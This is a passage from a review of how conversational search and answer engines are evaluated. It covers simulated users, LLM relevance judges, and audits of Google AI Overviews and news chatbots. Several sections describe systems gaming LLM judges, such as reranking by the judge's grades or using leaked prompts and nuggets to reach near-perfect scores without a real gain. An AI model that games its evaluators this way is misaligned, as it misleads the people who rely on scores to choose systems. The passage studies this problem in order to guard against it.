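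The 2026 task varies the user's behavior. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026) describes 15 conversations from earlier years and four versions of the simulated user. In a given conversation, the versions share a goal and profile but differ in traits such as patience and command of the language. Not every version is used in every conversation, so there are 44 combinations. According to a call for participants circulated by ELRA, the European Language Resources Association, each conversation continues until the simulated user ends it. If an impatient user left early, needless questions would finally count against a system.

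### How realistic the simulated users are

Gohsen and colleagues ran three shared tasks with simulated users in 2025, only one of which compared the simulators with real people. This small task, at the Sim4IA workshop, used 160 sessions from the logs of CORE, an academic search engine. Each simulator was given the earlier part of a session and had to make ten guesses at what the person would type next.

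The organizers received results from 62 simulators. Most of the automatic ones scored around 0.7 for similarity in meaning to what the person had typed, about the same as entries produced wholly or partly by hand. A simple rule-based program scored highest, but its ten guesses were almost identical, so the organizers added a measure that rewards varied guesses. They have since released the data as *Sim4IA-Bench*, a fairly small benchmark and the first public one to link real search sessions with simulated next queries.

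Predicting the next query is also easier than it looks, because people often change only a word or two between searches. Doing it well doesn't show whether a simulator would express confusion, boredom or curiosity at the same points as a person.

The other two tasks show what can go wrong. In iKAT, the simulated user sometimes took the system's role, thanking the system for its curiosity or offering to answer more questions. This happened mostly at the end of a conversation, and sometimes the system then mixed up the roles too. The nine users had different interests but wrote and searched in much the same way. In trials, models with up to seven billion parameters strayed from the topic too often to be usable, so the organizers chose the much larger GPT-4.1.

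The third task, at the Touché evaluation lab, had systems debate a simulated opponent based on Llama 3.1. The opponent spoke first, often in the style of a political speech, and the systems copied that style, which made the debates hard for human assessors to follow. The opponent also sometimes argued for the other side by mistake and rarely reacted to what the system had said. Gohsen and colleagues recommend running each conversation several times, preferably with different simulators, so that one simulator's errors don't decide the result.

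None of the three tasks tested whether simulated users rank systems in the same order as real users do. A study could measure this with Kendall's tau, as TREC did for automatic nuggets, but it would need real people to talk to every system. Gohsen and colleagues name validating simulators as a main open problem, and a User Simulation track at TREC 2026 is meant to work on it. They also argue that a simulator can be useful without being realistic, as a crash test dummy is. That seems right for finding out whether a system breaks down when a user is rude or changes the subject, but an unrealistic simulator doesn't help much in deciding which of two working systems people would prefer.

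### Live studies

Testing with real users avoids the problem of mismatched replies, since each person responds to the system being tested. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) describes a system that talked with thousands of Amazon Alexa users during a 2018 competition, and users rated a large share of the conversations. The paper also explains that such studies are rare because researchers need a fully working system and enough people to use it in a realistic setting. Amazon's competition supplied the users, but for general conversation rather than search.

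Live conversations have no reference answer for each turn, so user satisfaction has become an important indicator of their quality, as *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) notes. But users' ratings can't reflect errors they haven't noticed. Jake Moffatt, for example, might have given Air Canada's chatbot full marks before he learned that its answer about his refund was wrong. Measuring satisfaction also requires a new user study after every change to the system.

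### One score for a whole conversation

Evaluators still have to score conversations with real or simulated users. iKAT's main measure for passage ranking is nDCG, averaged over all turns with equal weights. This assumes that every user stays until the last turn.

Lipani, Carterette and Yilmaz (2021), in *How Am I Doing?*, proposed a measure called expected conversation satisfaction, which takes into account that users may leave. It extends the reader model from single statements to turns. Let s(t) be the score of turn t, and let c(t) be the chance that the user is still there to see it. In a simplified form,

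Expected satisfaction = s(1) × c(1) + s(2) × c(2) + … + s(n) × c(n)

The full measure also divides a topic into subtopics and models how users move between them.

Suppose system A answers immediately and scores 0.4 on each of two turns. System B first asks a clarifying question, which scores 0 because it contains no information, then uses the reply to give an answer that scores 0.9.

| Share of users who stay for turn 2 | System A | System B | Better system |
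|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | B |
| 80% | 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 | 0 + 0.72 = 0.72 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 | A |

B's question is worth asking only if more than 80% of users stay to answer it. An evaluator who takes the plain average over turns would choose B without considering how many users stay.

The table assumes that both systems lose the same share of users, but people may leave for different reasons. Some of A's users leave because the first answer was enough, while B's leave without an answer. If 90% of B's users stay because its question is short and sensible, B scores 0.81 and beats A even if all of A's users stay. The chance of staying therefore has to come from data on how people respond to each kind of turn, which a simulated user who never gives up can't provide.

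Adding up the scores for each turn can also reward a system for taking longer to answer. If every user stays for all three turns, a system that gives weaker answers worth 0.4 each gets a total of 1.2, which is higher than the 0.9 for a system that gives a complete answer in one turn. To prevent this, the evaluator has to give credit only for new information in each turn, or subtract a penalty for the user's time.

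### The CAFE framework

A single number also doesn't show how a conversation went. In 2024, 22 specialists in search, recommendation and language technology met at Dagstuhl and drew up the Conversational Agents Framework for Evaluation (CAFE), which Bauer and colleagues published in 2025. An evaluator using CAFE makes six decisions before measuring anything. The table shows these decisions for the washing-machine buyer.

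| Component | What the evaluator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder goals | Whose aims count | The buyer wants a suitable machine with little effort, and the shop wants a sale |
| Tasks | What people use the system for | Choosing among many machines when the requirements are unclear |
| User aspects | Which differences between people matter | How much the buyer knows about washing machines |
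| Criteria | What counts as doing well | Correct facts, and a decision the buyer is confident in |
| Methodology | How to collect evidence | A controlled study with people who are buying a machine |
| Measures | Which numbers to record | Share of correct statements, and confidence on a questionnaire |

According to Bauer and colleagues, any criterion that concerns the user's experience can only be evaluated with real users. By that standard, iKAT's satisfaction ratings are only an approximation, because they came from NIST assessors who imagined how satisfied they would be in the place of a simulated user.

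CAFE also replaces one final assessment with a sequence of probes, which are measurements at different points in the conversation. A probe can be anything from a single number to a video of the user. For the washing-machine buyer, an evaluator might check the facts in every reply, ask about the buyer's confidence halfway through and at the end, and ask a month later whether the machine was a good choice. The last probe could expose a system that is good at reassuring people about bad purchases. Bauer and colleagues classify the standard CAsT and iKAT tasks as single-interaction experiments.

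The framework leaves open the hardest choices, including which measures to use, how often to probe and how to combine the results. Bauer and colleagues argue that no one set of measures suits every case. They also list as an open question whether it is sound to average over a conversation, since its turns depend on one another. In the two-turn example, CAFE would prompt the evaluator to consider both patient and impatient users but wouldn't specify the proportion of each, and the choice between A and B depends on that proportion. CAFE also assumes that each conversation serves a single need, although Bauer and colleagues list switching between tasks as typical of this kind of search.

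Timo Breuer, Johannes Kiesel and Benno Stein worked on CAFE and also helped organize the 2025 shared tasks. Their account of the lessons from those tasks, written with Gohsen and others, doesn't cite CAFE. But the interactive iKAT task is close to a short sequence of probes, because assessors rate the system on each of the simulator's questions and then rate the whole dialogue.

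## Language models as judges

The automatic methods in the previous sections use a language model, called an LLM judge, for work that human assessors used to do, such as looking for a nugget in an answer or checking a sentence against its citation. The most disputed use of LLM judges is grading how relevant a passage is to a query, the basic judgment behind every test collection. The dispute also matters for evaluating generated answers, because AutoNuggetizer can draw its facts from passages that a model has graded and most of the objections apply to any LLM judge.

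### How a model grades a passage

Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert human labelers to grade search results since late 2022. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's researchers chose the prompt whose grades agreed best with feedback from real searchers. The researchers found that the model could do substantially better than outside human judges, and they regularly check its grades against those of trained assessors. UMBRELA, the program that TREC's RAG track used in 2024, is an open-source version of Bing's method.

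The software gives the model a query, a passage and definitions of the grades, and asks it for a numerical grade. UMBRELA uses a four-point scale, as did the 2024 LLMJudge challenge, a contest for automatic graders that Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Judging the Judges*. The table paraphrases the contest's definitions and adds invented passages for the query "how many planets are in the solar system".

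| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Is about the query and contains the exact answer | A short page that says there are eight planets |
| 2, highly relevant | Has some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material | A long history of astronomy that mentions the eight planets once |
| 1, related | Seems related but doesn't answer the query | An article about Saturn's rings |
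| 0, irrelevant | Has nothing to do with the query | A soup recipe |

The definitions don't mention truth, so a 1995 encyclopedia page that says there are nine planets could also get a 3.

For the long requests of 2025, the RAG track used a similar prompt with five grades. A passage got a 2 if it covered one part of the request in detail, a 3 for two or three parts and a 4 for four or more. The model also had to take off one grade for some irrelevant material and two for a lot. NIST assessors used the same five grades, but the scale Upadhyay and colleagues describe for them has no such deduction.

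Small choices in how a language model is prompted affect the scores it gives. The LLMJudge challenge collected 42 sets of grades for the same passages. Some prompts asked for a number straight away, others asked for reasoning first, and others split relevance into aspects such as exactness and coverage. Rahmani and colleagues found that many of the methods ranked search systems consistently but differed in how generously they scored them.

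### The case for automatic grading

Grading by hand is slow and expensive. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a large evaluation such as TREC at tens of thousands of dollars. A model can grade results for any number of queries almost at once. It can also grade passages that no assessor has seen, so evaluators no longer have to count them as irrelevant.

The main evidence that such grades are good enough is that they rank systems much as human grades do. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) summarizes this evidence before arguing against it. In 2023, Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 regrade the results of a 2021 TREC track, and the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.86 with the human one. In 2024, the RAG track's organizers got 0.89 with UMBRELA for 75 runs. Their queries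 were new, so the model could not have learned the human grades in training. The organizers also had the model filter passages for the assessors and had the assessors correct the model's grades, but neither method brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one. They concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace human grades for measuring the performance of whole runs.

Automatic nugget counting and citation checking have reached similar agreement on how runs rank. In 2025, the assessors and the models also agreed on the two best of the 46 retrieval runs. The top run's nDCG was 0.69 with the assessors' grades and 0.68 with the models'.

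Human assessors also disagree with one another. Balog and colleagues cite a study in which large models agreed with assessors on whether a passage was relevant about as often as assessors agreed with each other. On finer grades of relevance, only the largest commercial models did as well. A model that disagrees with one assessor may therefore be no worse a judge than a second assessor.

### Single passages and the best systems

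Agreement on individual passages is much weaker than agreement on rankings of runs. In a separate task of the 2025 RAG track, participants graded passages and the organizers compared their grades with the assessors'. The best runs had an agreement of 30% to 34%. Upadhyay and colleagues call this measure pairwise agreement and report it even for runs that did not use the assessors' grading scale, so it may count pairs of passages in the same order instead of identical grades. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is easier to interpret. The best value was 0.21, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and one run with 32% agreement had a kappa of 0.01, hardly better than chance.

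As with nuggets, rankings of runs hide many of these errors. Very weak systems can also inflate the agreement between rankings, since any judge can tell them from good ones. When Clarke and Dietz removed the 15 lowest of the 75 runs from 2024, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Among the 20 best runs it was 0.51, which means that the judge and the assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth by the human grades, and the assessors' top run ranked sixth by UMBRELA's.

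Some of this disagreement must be noise, because the human ranking was based on only 27 queries and had no error bars. But researchers usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing systems, and UMBRELA was least reliable for that comparison.

### A judge is also a ranker

Clarke and Dietz have a deeper objection that would hold even if the agreement were better. A program that can grade passages for relevance can also sort them by grade, which makes it a search system. They quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who writes that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem".

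*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses BM25, an older method that ranks documents by matching words, to illustrate the problem. If an evaluator treated BM25's top ten results as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would take the test seriously. A language model ranks documents much better than BM25, but when one is the judge, a system that sorted its results by the judge's grades would get a perfect score for the same reason.

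Soboroff also argues that the judging model sets a ceiling on measured performance. If a new system finds a relevant passage that the judge doesn't recognize as relevant, the system loses points even though it outperformed the judge.

TREC's assessors are not the people who typed the queries, so their grades are also an approximation. Clarke and Dietz respond that search systems exist to serve people, and that only a person with a task can determine whether information is useful. A more modest argument for human assessors is that their mistakes are mostly independent of the systems they grade. A language model judge and a search system built on similar models are likely to make the same mistakes, which the evaluation then counts as successes.

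In 2024, a University of Waterloo team entered a run designed to exploit UMBRELA, the language model judge. The team gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and sorted them mainly by those grades. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human assessors'. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a system doesn't need an exact copy of the judge to benefit.

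Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each submitted run by UMBRELA's grades and compared the rankings of the runs again.

| Runs compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
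| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five runs means that the judge and the assessors ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve runs also had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors' grades.

Across the same 60 runs, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63, which more than doubled the share of pairs of runs in the wrong order, from 8% to 18%. The drop is sometimes given as 0.89 to 0.63, but the 0.89 covers all 75 runs. Agreement on the order of the best runs was already low before reordering, which lowered tau for the top 20 only from 0.51 to 0.44. The simulation was also a worst case, because the systems used the exact grades by which they were later scored.

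Reordering by UMBRELA's grades also improved most runs according to the human assessors. A second Waterloo run, which reordered the organizers' baseline using a model's grades, rose from ninth place to fourth with the human grades. LLM judges are therefore good components for a search system, and honest developers have good reason to use them. Clarke and Dietz expect LLM judges and people to agree less as more developers do so.

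### Do judges favor systems built on language models?

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for such a bias without designing a system to exploit it. They used queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and compared several ways of reordering the same 100 passages. One used the human grades to put the passages in the ideal order, and others used language models. The table gives nDCG for 2019, calculated with human grades and with grades from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

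| Order of the passages | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Best language-model ranker, using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Ideal order according to human grades | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The ideal order scored highest of the three on the human grades, but the judge rated the language-model ranker much higher. The judge also rated that ranker much higher than worse versions of the ideal order, made by swapping good and bad passages. Several of these versions still beat every language-model ranker on the human grades.

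The researchers built the ideal order from the human grades, so it was bound to score highest on them, and the experiment can't show whose grades were right. It does show that the judge assessed relevance much more like the rankers than like the human assessors. A system that ranks well in an unfamiliar way could score below an ordinary language-model ranker for this reason alone.

### Scores when a system knows the judge

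Nuggets may not avoid the problem if a system has seen them or can guess them, because it can then sort its results by those facts. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with its own system, Crucible, which wrote reports with citations for 19 requests from a 2024 TREC track. The assessors had written the nuggets for these requests without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, an automated version of the ARGUE method, which ran on the same model as Crucible, Meta's Llama 3.3.

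| What the system had in advance | What happened to the judge's scores |
|---|---|
| The general design of the evaluation | 16% to 100% higher than those of GINGER, a similar system built for another evaluation |
| The judge's prompts | Citation support rose by 18% to 20%, while nugget recall mostly fell |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59% |
| The prompts and the nuggets | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

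The comparison with GINGER is the weakest evidence here, because the two systems also differ in other ways. The near-perfect scores are stronger evidence. Dietz and colleagues don't regard them as a real achievement, and they read two Crucible reports on one topic to look for a difference that people would notice. Crucible wrote one report without inside knowledge and the other with both the prompts and the nuggets.

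The system's own developers could not agree on which report contained more relevant facts. The ordinary one had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements. The other named the parties, such as the chemical company Bayer, more clearly, and one of the researchers trusted its citations more. The developers compared reports on only one topic, which can't settle how much the reports improved. But if the system were really close to perfect, its report should have been easier to tell from the ordinary one.

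Results from TREC 2025 suggest the same. On one track, which Auto-ARGUE graded, filtering Crucible's sentences with the judge's own citation check raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and every version that used the filter scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On the RAG track, human assessors gave versions of the system a weighted precision of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The judge's scores no longer reflected differences that were clear to people, though the comparison is rough because the two tracks set different tasks.

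Competitors should not have the exact nuggets in advance, but Crucible guessed at least one without help, a question about how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing is probably easier when a language model drafts the list and people only edit it, as on the RAG track, because a competing system can get a similar draft from a similar model.

### Other ways a judge can mislead

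*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* catalogs 14 ways that evaluation with language models can fail, several of which are forms of circularity, which can occur without anyone cheating. Balog and colleagues note that parts of Bing's ranking system are trained on grades from a language model. If the same model then graded the results, Bing's scores would rise whenever its rankings moved closer to the model's preferences, even if users were no happier. Microsoft guards against this by checking the model's grades against those of trained assessors.

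A language model tends to give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, so GPT-4 may score a GPT-4 system's answers higher even when people find them no better than others. Valence, which offers workplace AI coaching, found that this bias inflated its scores compared with human ratings. It now uses one model to write and another to grade, and calibrates the grader on human-labeled examples.

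Balog and colleagues found no such preference when a model graded passages for relevance. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions, and the rewritten passages did not get higher grades. The difference may come from the task, because rewriting a passage barely changes which query it answers, while style can more easily sway a judge choosing between two complete answers. The test also covered only one pair of models, both from the same family.

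**LLM judges may lack the diversity of human assessors.** Assessors from different backgrounds may disagree about whether an answer is useful, and their disagreement is information about the answer. If one model grades everything, its preferences become the standard, and unusual but valid answers may consistently score poorly. Prompting the model to adopt different personas may help, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that this has limits. Measuring the lost diversity requires judgments from a varied group of people.

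**People may accept the model's grades too readily.** Many evaluators address these problems by having a person check the judge's grades. But people who see the model's answer first often accept it even when it is clearly wrong, and they do so more as they get tired. This anchoring may have affected TREC's edited nugget lists and support grades. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests adding deliberately wrong grades to the work and rewarding the assessors who catch them. If assessors miss most of the wrong grades, the human check is not working.

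A language model can rate an irrelevant page as relevant because somebody has scattered the words of the query through it, a trick that website owners have long used on search engines. Model providers also update or retire their models, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last year's evaluation with the same judge.

### Keeping the judge secret

Most of the proposed remedies try to keep the judge independent of the systems. The simplest is blind evaluation, in which the organizers don't reveal the judge's model, prompt or nuggets until the systems have submitted their answers. Dietz and colleagues recommend it because of the Crucible results. It would stop a system from filtering its sentences with the judge's prompt, but not from sharing the judge's general preferences. Waterloo's run did well in 2024 with a prompt that was only similar to the judge's.

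Keeping an evaluation secret also makes it harder for other researchers to reuse. Balog and colleagues ask researchers to publish the exact model, prompt and settings so that others can repeat the evaluation, but developers of the next system can also see everything that is published. *Insider Knowledge* proposes a compromise: sharing test collections through a platform that runs the evaluation and keeps the prompts and nuggets hidden.

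The conflict is just as strong when people write the lists. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for a TREC task on helping readers decide whether to trust a news article. The judge compares systems' output with human-written rubrics, and its prompt includes examples labeled by TREC assessors. Its rankings agreed with the assessors' about as well as those of earlier judges did, and the researchers released the rubrics so that others can score new systems. But developers can now build a system around those rubrics, and a high score for that system would mean less.

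### Dividing the work between people and models

Dietz would have people write the nuggets and let the model only match them (see the section on completeness). She argues that the two usual ways of involving people both fail. People who correct the model's proposals end up rubber-stamping them, and people who grade long answers from scratch get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. Writing down what an answer should contain is a smaller, more concrete job, and other people can inspect the result.

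Humans created all the nuggets in the Crucible study, but the system still reached near-perfect scores once it had those nuggets and the judge's prompts. Human nuggets are therefore a safeguard only as long as systems can't see or predict them.

Balog and colleagues would instead use LLM judges as a first filter. A developer with fifty versions of a system could have a model grade them all, then pay people to assess the few that look promising. The final decision would be based on human assessments or, better still, tests on real users. The design company Canva takes a similar approach to evaluating search in private files, which its staff aren't allowed to read. A language model generates the documents and queries, so the right result is known in advance, and Canva then tests promising changes on real users.

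However, a judge used as a filter can reject the wrong systems. In Balog and colleagues' experiment, the judge rated the ideal order below ordinary language-model rankers, so a developer who trusted it would never have shown that order to an assessor. Having people assess a few of the low-scoring versions too would show how often this happens.

### Testing the judges

Each TREC track has chosen its own judge, and according to TREC Auto-Judge, a new track that compares judges, there is little evidence that the choices are the best ones. Its organizers remove the teams' names from answers submitted to other TREC tracks and pass the answers to the judges. Each judge scores and ranks every run, and the organizers later compare its ranking with the one from human assessors.

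Farzi and colleagues describe three ways to compare a language model judge with people. The first measures how well their rankings of systems agree, and some versions give more weight to the best systems, where UMBRELA was weakest. The second measures how often the judge gives the same labels as people, and the third measures how often it prefers the same answer in a pair. The judges finish before the human grades exist, so no model can have learned those grades in training. Teams can also submit their judge as a program, which lets the organizers rerun it with newer models or on documents altered to fool it.

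The Auto-Judge pilot used runs from four TREC 2025 tracks. For the first full test, the organizers released runs from two 2026 tracks in August and gave teams until October 14 to submit their rankings. They scheduled the comparison with human assessments for after the TREC 2026 conference. Clarke and Dietz predict that language model judges will get worse as more systems use language models to rank and filter. Testing this requires more than one year of results, which the track could provide because it is meant to repeat with new systems.

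### Guidelines for using a judge

Researchers who use a language model as a judge now have published rules to follow. Balog and colleagues ask them to grade every system with the same judge and the same settings. This rules out combining existing human grades with a model's grades for passages that assessors never saw. With that mix, an older system would have mostly human grades and a newer one mostly the model's, which tend to be more generous. Balog and colleagues also recommend using several models and checking a sample of their grades against people's. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* adds that a model should not grade systems built on models from its own family.

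*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also sets conditions for relying on a judge in a research paper. Someone must have recently compared the judge's assessments with people's. The paper should report other measures alongside the judge's results. The researchers must show that the judge did not influence the systems it grades, and they must measure and discuss its biases.

The requirement to rule out influence is the hardest to meet. A team can promise that it never used UMBRELA, but it usually can't find out whether a commercial model was trained on another model's grades. Two teams that have never been in contact may also both use GPT-4o, one to write answers and the other to judge them.

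## Audits of answer engines in public use

TREC tests systems that their developers choose to submit. To test a commercial answer engine, outsiders have to use it as the public does, by sending it questions and examining the answers. They can't see which model produced an answer or all the text the model was given. Researchers call this an audit, and Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of four engines was an early example.

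### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe an audit that ran from March 13 to April 21, 2026. It had five steps:

1. Each day, the researchers collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular in the US, in 19 categories. This gave them 55,393 queries, counting those that came up more than once.
2. Their software typed each query into Google in a fresh browser with no search history. It saved the AI Overview, if one appeared, with its citations and the other results on the first page.
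3. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into claims that stated one fact each.
4. The same model compared every claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.
5. The researchers looked up each cited website in a published list that scores credibility from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.41.

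Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word, such as "how" or "does", and 9.5% for the rest. The table shows how the model labeled the 98,020 claims, with examples from the audit.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
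| Vague | A cited page supports it in looser terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gives that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page says it only loops around) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

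The last three labels together make up the audit's headline figure, the 11.0% of claims that the cited pages did not support. In most of these cases the pages didn't contain the information.

A claim can be true even if its citations don't support it. Coachella may well sell tickets through AXS. The audit showed only that readers could not confirm this from the cited pages.

The unsupported claims were spread over many overviews. About 42% of overviews had none, and fewer than 3% had support for less than half of their claims. The same result could therefore be reported as 11% of claims being unsupported or as 58% of overviews containing at least one.

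### Unread pages and the choice of judge

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why 11.0% may be too high. The first is that web pages change. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. Google had taken temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers on the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them, often hours or days later. Searches about school closings had the same problem.

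The second reason is that the software didn't read social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations. A claim that came from a YouTube video could look unsupported as a result. If these sites supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

The judge model may have erred in the opposite direction. Two people checked 100 of its labels, 20 of each kind, and found 98 correct. Both mistakes were too generous, and one was among the 20 "clear" labels. An error rate of one in twenty on that label would affect about 4,000 claims. But 20 labels are too few to estimate the rate, and some of those claims might belong under "vague", which still counts as support.

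*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* shows how much the choice of judge can affect an audit's results. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for answers based on YouTube videos and collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video. Three language models then compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that Xu and colleagues used, tended to be lenient.

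Few of the unsupported claims in the video audit contradicted the video. More often the model added a precise detail that the video didn't contain, such as an exact percentage, or stated something more strongly than the video did. The judges couldn't see the videos, so they would also have marked a number as unsupported if it appeared only on the screen.

### The choice of questions

The 13.7% figure comes from trending searches, which aren't typical of searches overall. More than half were about sports. The most common length was two words, and only 3.4% of queries that short produced an overview. Only 278 queries were about health, and 27% of those produced an overview.

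In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found that Google showed overviews for 96.4% of their 3,611 health questions. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and half were longer than 30 words. The two audits also ran five months apart, so Google may have changed how often it shows overviews in that time.

Results for politics differ almost as much. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 7.5% of trending political searches, while the ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research center, reports that nearly half of the political and news searches in its study produced one. An audit's activation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of queries.

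Most auditors also search without a search history. Xu and colleagues used a new browser each time and connected from a single data center in Virginia. For *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) had seven people ask ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews mental health questions while logged out. This keeps past searches from distorting the results, but it leaves open whether somebody with a Google account and years of searches would see the same answers.

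### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support than Xu and colleagues did. An automatic checker, HallOumi, rated 47.1% of the statements with checkable citations as supported. The checker was stricter than human coders on a sample of 100 statements, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. In the trending-query audit, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

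The two audits used different tests of support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to each statement. Agnoli and colleagues also used longer and harder questions, and support fell as the questions became more complex. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

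HealthBench also comes with marking schemes written by doctors, which Agnoli and colleagues used to assess the content of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the marking. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points and lost most of the rest through omissions, partly because the marking schemes were designed for somewhat longer chatbot replies. They did well on emergencies, with 94.9% recommending care with the right urgency.

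For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific wrong or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with support (0.01), and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. One possible explanation is post-rationalization, the problem Wallat and colleagues studied. Another is that many of the cited pages are not good enough to improve the answer. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because that would require running Gemini with and without search.

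*The New York Times* commissioned a test of AI Overviews from Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi kept the 1,609 questions for which its software could find every cited passage. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had every claim supported by the cited passages. Those passages supported 67% of all claims.

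In overviews with the right answer, the sources supported about 68% of claims, compared with roughly half in overviews with the wrong one. Support was therefore a weak guide to accuracy on these questions. Oumi also tested 158 questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while fully supported answers fell from 52% to 38%, so a newer model can be more accurate even as its answers become harder to check.

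### News audits and their definitions of error

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight chatbots that can search the web. It gave them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

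The test used excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the article within the first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine, though few people would ask a chatbot to do it. The chatbots also rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers. These rates are out of date because newer models have replaced those tested.

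Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists rate AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from the broadcasting association AIB, reports that 45% of all answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

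The EBU and BBC define a problem broadly. The toolkit they published alongside the study counts refusing a legitimate question and sounding overconfident as problems, though neither would be an error in a check of claims against pages. They found improvement since the BBC's own earlier study, but warn that the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

The table shows why the headline rates can't be put in one ranking.

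| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches | A claim that the overview's cited pages didn't support, or disagreed about | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | A cited statement that its own cited pages didn't support | 43% of checkable statements, after correction |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | A claim that the cited passages didn't support | 33% of claims |
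| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Medical, economic and general questions, answered from videos | A claim that the video's text didn't support | 3.7% to 18.7% of claims |
| CJR | Excerpts from news articles | The wrong article, publisher or link | Over 60% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | Questions about the news | Any significant problem, in a journalist's opinion | 45% of answers |

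Some of these audits count claims and others count answers, and a long answer has more chances to contain a mistake. Xu and colleagues' 11% of claims corresponds to 58% of overviews, which looks worse than the 45% in the news study. But a journalist might not consider one missing detail about ticket sales a significant problem.

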